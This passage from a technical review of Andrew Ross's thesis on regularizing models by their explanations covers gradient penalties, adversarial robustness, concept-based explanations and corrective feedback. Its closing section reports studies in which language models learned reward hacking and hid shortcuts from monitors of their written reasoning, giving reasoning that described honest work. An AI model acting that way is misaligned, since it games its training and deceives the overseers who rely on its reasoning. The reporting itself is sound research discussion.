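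$$\frac{\ell_0-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*}\ge\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss, and the network is always correct when the loss is below $\ell_0$. $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error from treating the loss as linear over input changes of up to $\varepsilon$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the L1 norm when the attack limits the change to each pixel. The formula shows why masking is dangerous. If $\omega$ is large, the loss can rise steeply a short distance away, so a small gradient gives no protection.

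To check for masking, Finlay and Oberman used four attacks, including one that needs no gradients, and kept the most successful result for each image. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. Attack sizes are fractions of the full range of pixel values.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
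| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty therefore protects networks substantially and takes less than half the training time of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman put adversarial training ahead by about 5 points, but against the larger attack, the network adversarially trained for that size was almost 13 points ahead, though it made many more errors on unaltered images. On ImageNet, where an error means the right label is not among the network's top five, the penalty reduced errors from 90.2% to 52.8% under the smaller attack but only from 98.9% to 95.9% under the larger one. They had no adversarially trained network for comparison on ImageNet.

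Five years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that a gradient penalty could nearly match adversarial training on ImageNet. They applied an L1 gradient penalty to a modern image network and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, at a perturbation size of 4/255. Its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for leading adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Both defences were about 77.5% accurate on unaltered images, and the penalty needed about 60% as much computation as adversarial training.

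They trace much of the earlier difficulty to the activation function, the simple operation that each unit in a network applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, has a sharp corner where its slope jumps, and training on a gradient penalty depends on how slopes change. In an older network trained with the penalty, replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised accuracy under attack from 6.8% to 30.0%. The same switch improved adversarial training by only one point. The poor results for gradient penalties in older networks may therefore be due more to ReLU than to the penalties themselves.

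### Do interpretability and robustness go together?

Ross ends the chapter with a broader claim. He suspects that any progress on interpretability or on robustness will probably be progress on both.

One way to test this is to train a network for clearer gradients and see whether it becomes more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image. Its accuracy under attack was 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained a classifier to match gradients that point towards a recognizable image of another class, which they took from an image-generating model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under one attack rose from zero to 55.4%, compared with 60.8% for adversarial training against that type of attack. With only 5,000 training images from another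 dataset, their method beat adversarial training by almost 20 points. Both experiments support Ross, because neither involved training on attacked images or explicitly penalizing the gradient's size.

Making a network more robust can also make its gradients clearer. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found recognizable gradients in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. So the effect isn't limited to adversarial training.

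In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient pictures from 1 to 5, including pictures from the adversarially trained networks that Ross's pilot left out. Pictures from ordinary networks averaged 2.08 for giving enough information to understand the decision, compared with 2.99 for adversarially trained networks. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. This is much better evidence than the pilot that people prefer the gradients of robust networks, but it doesn't show that those gradients help people understand the networks. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how well the highlighted pixels identified what drove the prediction. With adversarial training, that score went from 0.22 to 0.21 on pictures of clothing and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The students also expressed more trust in networks that were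 less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%.

All of these studies assess interpretability by the input gradient, which most attacks also exploit, so some connection between robustness and interpretability is almost guaranteed. The link is less consistent for other kinds of explanation. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) reports that robust networks scored better than ordinary ones on gradient-based explanations, but not on explanations that perturb the input or use the network's internal activations. However, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) found that a model that recognizes emotion in music using human-readable concepts withstood attacks about as well as adversarially trained networks, even though it had not been trained on attacks.

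In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the same text, using adversarial attacks on only one. He then looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces each model's skill at working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. To recover 95% of the skill, he needed 2,000 connections in the adversarially trained model and 16,000 in the ordinary one. At 85% the two models tied, and at 70% the ordinary model needed fewer. Adversarial training therefore made the explanation of this behaviour much shorter only when the explanation had to be nearly complete.

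Part of that simplicity may come from the model learning less. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model's score dropped from 0.67 to 0.44. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi found that adversarially trained models have less overlap between their internal features, but also drop more features and represent less of their input. However, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduced the number of features in narrow networks but increased it in wide ones.

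## Explanations in human concepts, and people correcting models

An input gradient explains a prediction feature by feature, but people seldom give reasons that way. In his fourth chapter, Ross borrows an example from the psychologist Frank Keil. If someone asks why John boarded a train from New Haven to New York, a good answer is that he had tickets for a Broadway show. Saying that he moved his right foot from the platform to the train and then his left would be equally true, but too detailed to be useful. Explanations in terms of pixels are often too detailed in the same way.

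Annotation masks are limited in the same way. A radiologist may know that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the direction of the X-ray, but no set of pixels stands for that direction. RRR failed on the coloured digits for a similar reason; colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Ross therefore looks for other kinds of explanation that training could regularize. Most of the chapter reviews other people's research and proposes ways to build on it. Apart from the tests of L1 and curvature penalties, its only new experiment uses toy images.

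### Decision trees and similar examples

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of simple tests, so a person can follow a short tree by hand. Researchers often explain a neural network by fitting a tree to its predictions, but an accurate tree may be too deep to read. In 2017, Wu, Hughes and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, trained networks that a shallow tree could approximate. They couldn't penalize the tree's depth directly because no formula gives the depth as a function of the network's weights, so there is no gradient to follow. Instead, they trained a second network to predict the depth from those weights and penalized the predicted depth. At some depths, their networks were more accurate than ordinary decision trees but still simple enough to explain with a tree. Ross suggests that the second network could also estimate how well the tree agrees with domain knowledge.

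Another way to explain a prediction is to show similar examples from the training data. Ross proposes that annotators mark pairs of examples as similar or dissimilar. The loss would then penalize a network for representing similar pairs very differently or dissimilar pairs almost identically.

Influence functions estimate how much a prediction would change if a given training example were left out. Ross expected them to take too much computation to include in a large network's loss function. Friedrich and colleagues later tested a penalty based on them, called RBR, and found that it slowed training and needed a cap on the loss to keep the gradients from exploding. RBR had the highest accuracy of their six methods on Decoy MNIST, at 99.1%, but on skin images it scored only 80.3%, against 88.4% for the uncorrected model.

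### Finding concepts in a network

Ross gives more space to explanations that use concepts, such as stripes or wheels. One method he reviews, by Been Kim and colleagues, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines by example. The user collects some images that show the concept and some that don't. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two groups, and its weights form a vector $v$ that points towards the concept. If $a$ is the network's activations for an image and $h(a)$ is its score for a class, the sensitivity to the concept is

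$$\nabla_a h(a)\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move towards the concept.

Feature visualization instead starts with a unit of the network and adjusts an image until that unit responds as strongly as possible. A person then decides what the image shows. Modern networks have too many units to inspect one at a time, so Chris Olah and colleagues sort them into a few groups. Ross warns that neither method guarantees that a human concept will match anything the network has learned.

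A disentangled representation is meant to provide that match, because separate numbers in it stand for separate meaningful factors. Ross would obtain one from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers $z$ and a decoder $g$ turns them back into an image. He would then feed the decoded image to the classifier $f$ and penalize the gradient with respect to any number $z_j$ that stands for an irrelevant concept. By the chain rule, this gradient is

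$$\frac{\partial f(g(z))}{\partial z_j}=\sum_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial g_d}{\partial z_j}.$$

The autoencoder's weights stay fixed, so training can shrink the gradient only by changing the classifier.

The formula shows how this penalty can target a concept that a mask on pixels cannot isolate. In an example that isn't in the thesis, an image has two pixels and can vary in two concepts, brightness and contrast. Raising the brightness by one unit adds 1 to both pixels, while raising the contrast by one unit adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. If the classifier's pixel gradients are 2 and −2, its sensitivity to brightness is $2-2=0$ and its sensitivity to contrast is $2+2=4$. A penalty on brightness would therefore not change the classifier, but a mask on either pixel would weaken its response to contrast.

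### The squares experiment

Ross tested the idea on images of a white square that varies in size, position and background colour. In the training images, small squares always have dark backgrounds and large squares have light ones, so either size or colour is enough to predict the label. He made two test sets, one where only size predicts the label and one where only colour does.

A normal network with one hidden layer scored about 75% on each test set, roughly what one would expect if it gave both cues equal weight. If the cues are independent, they agree on half the images, which such a network gets right, and conflict on the other half, where it is right about half the time.

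Ross then trained an autoencoder to separate size from colour and placed it, with its weights fixed, in front of two new classifiers. He trained the classifiers together with the simultaneous version of find-another-explanation, which penalizes models for having similar gradients. This time he applied the penalty to gradients with respect to the autoencoder's disentangled representation instead of the pixels. Each classifier was almost perfect on one test set and no better than chance on the other, so one had evidently learned to use size and the other colour. Ross says that penalizing pixel gradients alone would have made these two networks very difficult to obtain.

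This is good evidence that the method works once the concepts are available, but Ross had to supply them. He trained the autoencoder with supervision, so somebody had already identified size and colour as the factors to separate. He says this step could in principle be unsupervised, but an autoencoder that sees only the confounded images may face the same ambiguity as the classifier. Size and colour change together in those images, so a single number could represent both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would work on a confound nobody suspects.

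### An interface built from soft rules

Ross ends the chapter with a design for a system in which people could correct a model by writing rules. The rules would be "soft", meaning that they may have exceptions, and the system would work out how much weight each one deserves. Ross takes this idea from existing software that uses imperfect rules to label data. Users could write four kinds of rule:

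- Two examples are alike for the purposes of the task.
- An example shows a certain concept.
- A group of features is related to a concept, or unrelated to it.
- A concept makes a prediction more or less likely, perhaps with an exception when another concept is present.

The system would turn each rule into an extra term in the loss. Ross gives a diagram but no formulas. In the pneumonia case, a rule that asthma raises the risk of death could become the penalty $\max(0,-\partial \hat y/\partial a)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted risk and $a$ stands for asthma. The penalty is zero when asthma raises the predicted risk and positive when asthma lowers it. This would improve on RRR, which can only push the effect of asthma towards zero.

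Ross names several obstacles, including that a rule about a concept has no effect until the model has a stable, differentiable representation of that concept. If the representation keeps changing during training, the rule's meaning changes with it. Ross proposes learning the concepts first and then holding them fixed, as he did in the squares experiment.

The model's concepts also have to match the user's, but its internal factors may not correspond one to one with human concepts. Developers could add some labels to bring the model closer to the user's understanding, or use feature visualization to help the user understand the model. Ross expects this matching to take several rounds, and he suggests that reaching a shared understanding may be the main work of teaching, whether or not the teachers and learners are human.

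A more basic problem is that even a good list of concepts may not be enough, because people often think in narratives. Ross notes that his own thesis opens with a point that was "easiest to express with a story". In the asthma case, for example, the concepts of asthma, intensive care and survival do not explain the misleading pattern without the story of how hospitals treated those patients. Ross mentions research on causal inference as relevant, particularly for models that make a sequence of decisions, but he considers only classifiers.

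### Measuring what people understand

All of these penalties rely on a formula for what makes an explanation good, such as the depth of a tree. The formula may not match what people find easy to understand. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, mention a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. They therefore measured interpretability directly, by timing people as they worked out what a model would predict. The score of a model $M$ on an input $x$ is

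$$\mathrm{HIS}(x,M)=\max\big(0,\;t_{\max}-\bar t(x,M)\big),$$

where $\bar t$ is the average response time and $t_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. The faster people can predict the model's answer, the higher the score.

Every measurement requires a user study, so the method is designed to need as few as possible. It trains many models and keeps only those that are accurate enough. Then it tests a few of them on people, estimates the response times for the rest from their similarity to the tested models, and next tests a model that looks promising or whose estimated response time is still uncertain. To get a varied set of neural networks, Lage and colleagues trained them together to have different input gradients, much as in find-another-explanation. User studies can therefore be used to choose among the models that such a procedure produces, although a model that people understand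 quickly may still have the wrong reasons for its predictions.

Lage and colleagues used decision trees on three datasets and neural networks on a fourth. The machine learning researchers who took part tended to favour different kinds of simplicity on different datasets, which suggests that no single formula, such as tree depth, will work for every task. In simulations, measuring the right kind of simplicity on a few examples gave better results than measuring the wrong kind precisely.

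The method is less direct for neural networks. People can't work through a whole network by hand, so they see a small tree that approximates the network near one input. Far from the decision boundary, there is nothing for a tree to approximate, and the method gives the network the best possible score. A network can therefore score well partly because few inputs lie near its boundary.

In 2021, Ross and others applied a similar approach to disentangled representations. They asked people to adjust the numbers in a representation until the decoded output matched a target, which is easier if people understand what each number does. The same year, Ross and Doshi-Velez studied hierarchical representations, in which some factors exist only when others are present. For example, beard length matters only for a face with a beard. A hierarchy has somewhat more structure than a flat list of concepts,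 but it is still not a narrative. Ross's doctoral dissertation combines training on explanations with learning representations that better match human concepts.

### Correcting a model with simulated feedback

Ross's interface remains a proposal, but Friedrich and colleagues tested a simpler kind of correction. In the process they study, a model explains its prediction, a person marks what is wrong with the explanation, and training uses the marks to revise the model. Their tests used masks generated by a program instead of marks from people, because the locations of the false cues were already known.

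On Decoy MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the gray squares. Incomplete masks also helped. When each mask covered only the top half of the square, RRR raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. On the clothing version of the task, the gains were 24.2 points with half masks and 31.1 with complete ones.

These results support Ross's decision to penalize marked features instead of altering them. Friedrich and colleagues also tried adding copies of the training images with the marked pixels randomized. With complete masks, this worked as well as RRR on Decoy MNIST. When the masks covered only half of each square, the gain fell from 20 points to 6.7 because the other half remained visible in the new images.

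They also used masks that covered neither the square nor the digit. Such masks contain no useful information, so they shouldn't change accuracy much. RRR gained 3.3 points on Decoy MNIST, but CDEP, the rival method from Rieger and colleagues, gained 17.8, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks. Most of CDEP's improvement on this task therefore seems to depend little on what the annotator marks.

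Real people could make worse mistakes than these. For example, they might mark part of the digit itself as irrelevant, which the simulated masks don't test.

RRR did not improve accuracy on the skin images, which was 88.4% without it and 88.1% with it, but it did change the explanations. Friedrich and colleagues measured the percentage of the confounding area that an explanation highlights as important. They used input gradients, LIME, and GradCAM, which produces a coarse map of important regions from a network's internal activations.

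| Confounding area highlighted | Decoy MNIST: ordinary | Decoy MNIST: RRR | Skin: ordinary | Skin: RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 63.6% | 58.9% |

RRR lowered every figure, but it lowered the input gradients most, as expected, because it penalizes them. The zero on Decoy MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the squares. Accuracy is better evidence, because the model trained with RRR scored 98.8% on test images with random squares, the same as a model trained on images without squares. It can hardly have relied on the squares much, so the 13.3% and 32.1% may largely be errors in GradCAM and LIME. GradCAM also failed to highlight the square in an example from the ordinary model, which clearly used the squares.

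There is no such check for the skin images. Friedrich and colleagues removed the images with coloured patches from the test set, but other false cues may remain. After they penalized the patches, the model's explanations highlighted the dark corners of some images, which nobody had marked. This fits Tao and Shokri's objection that a model can switch from one false cue to another. It also shows a benefit of repeated correction, because a person who sees the new explanations can then mark the corners. Friedrich and colleagues did not test this second round.

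### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like the kind of explanation Ross wanted, because it uses human concepts and can tell a story. But training a model to write better reasons may not change what the model does.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The passage concerns reward hacking, which means using shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure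 of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

The run was small and did not contribute to a released model. But in another comparable Google run, where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Google was not testing Ross's method, so the comparison is only an analogy. Ross argues that correcting an explanation will correct the model's behaviour if the explanation is faithful. An input gradient is computed from the function that makes the prediction, so a model can't change its gradient at an input without changing how it responds near that input. Written reasoning is another output of the model and is not mathematically tied to the causes of the answer. A model can therefore reduce a penalty on its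 reasoning by leaving something out while still taking the same shortcuts.

Written reasoning can also become unfaithful when the penalty has another purpose. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to take shortcuts during training. In runs with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it gave before training, the models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.
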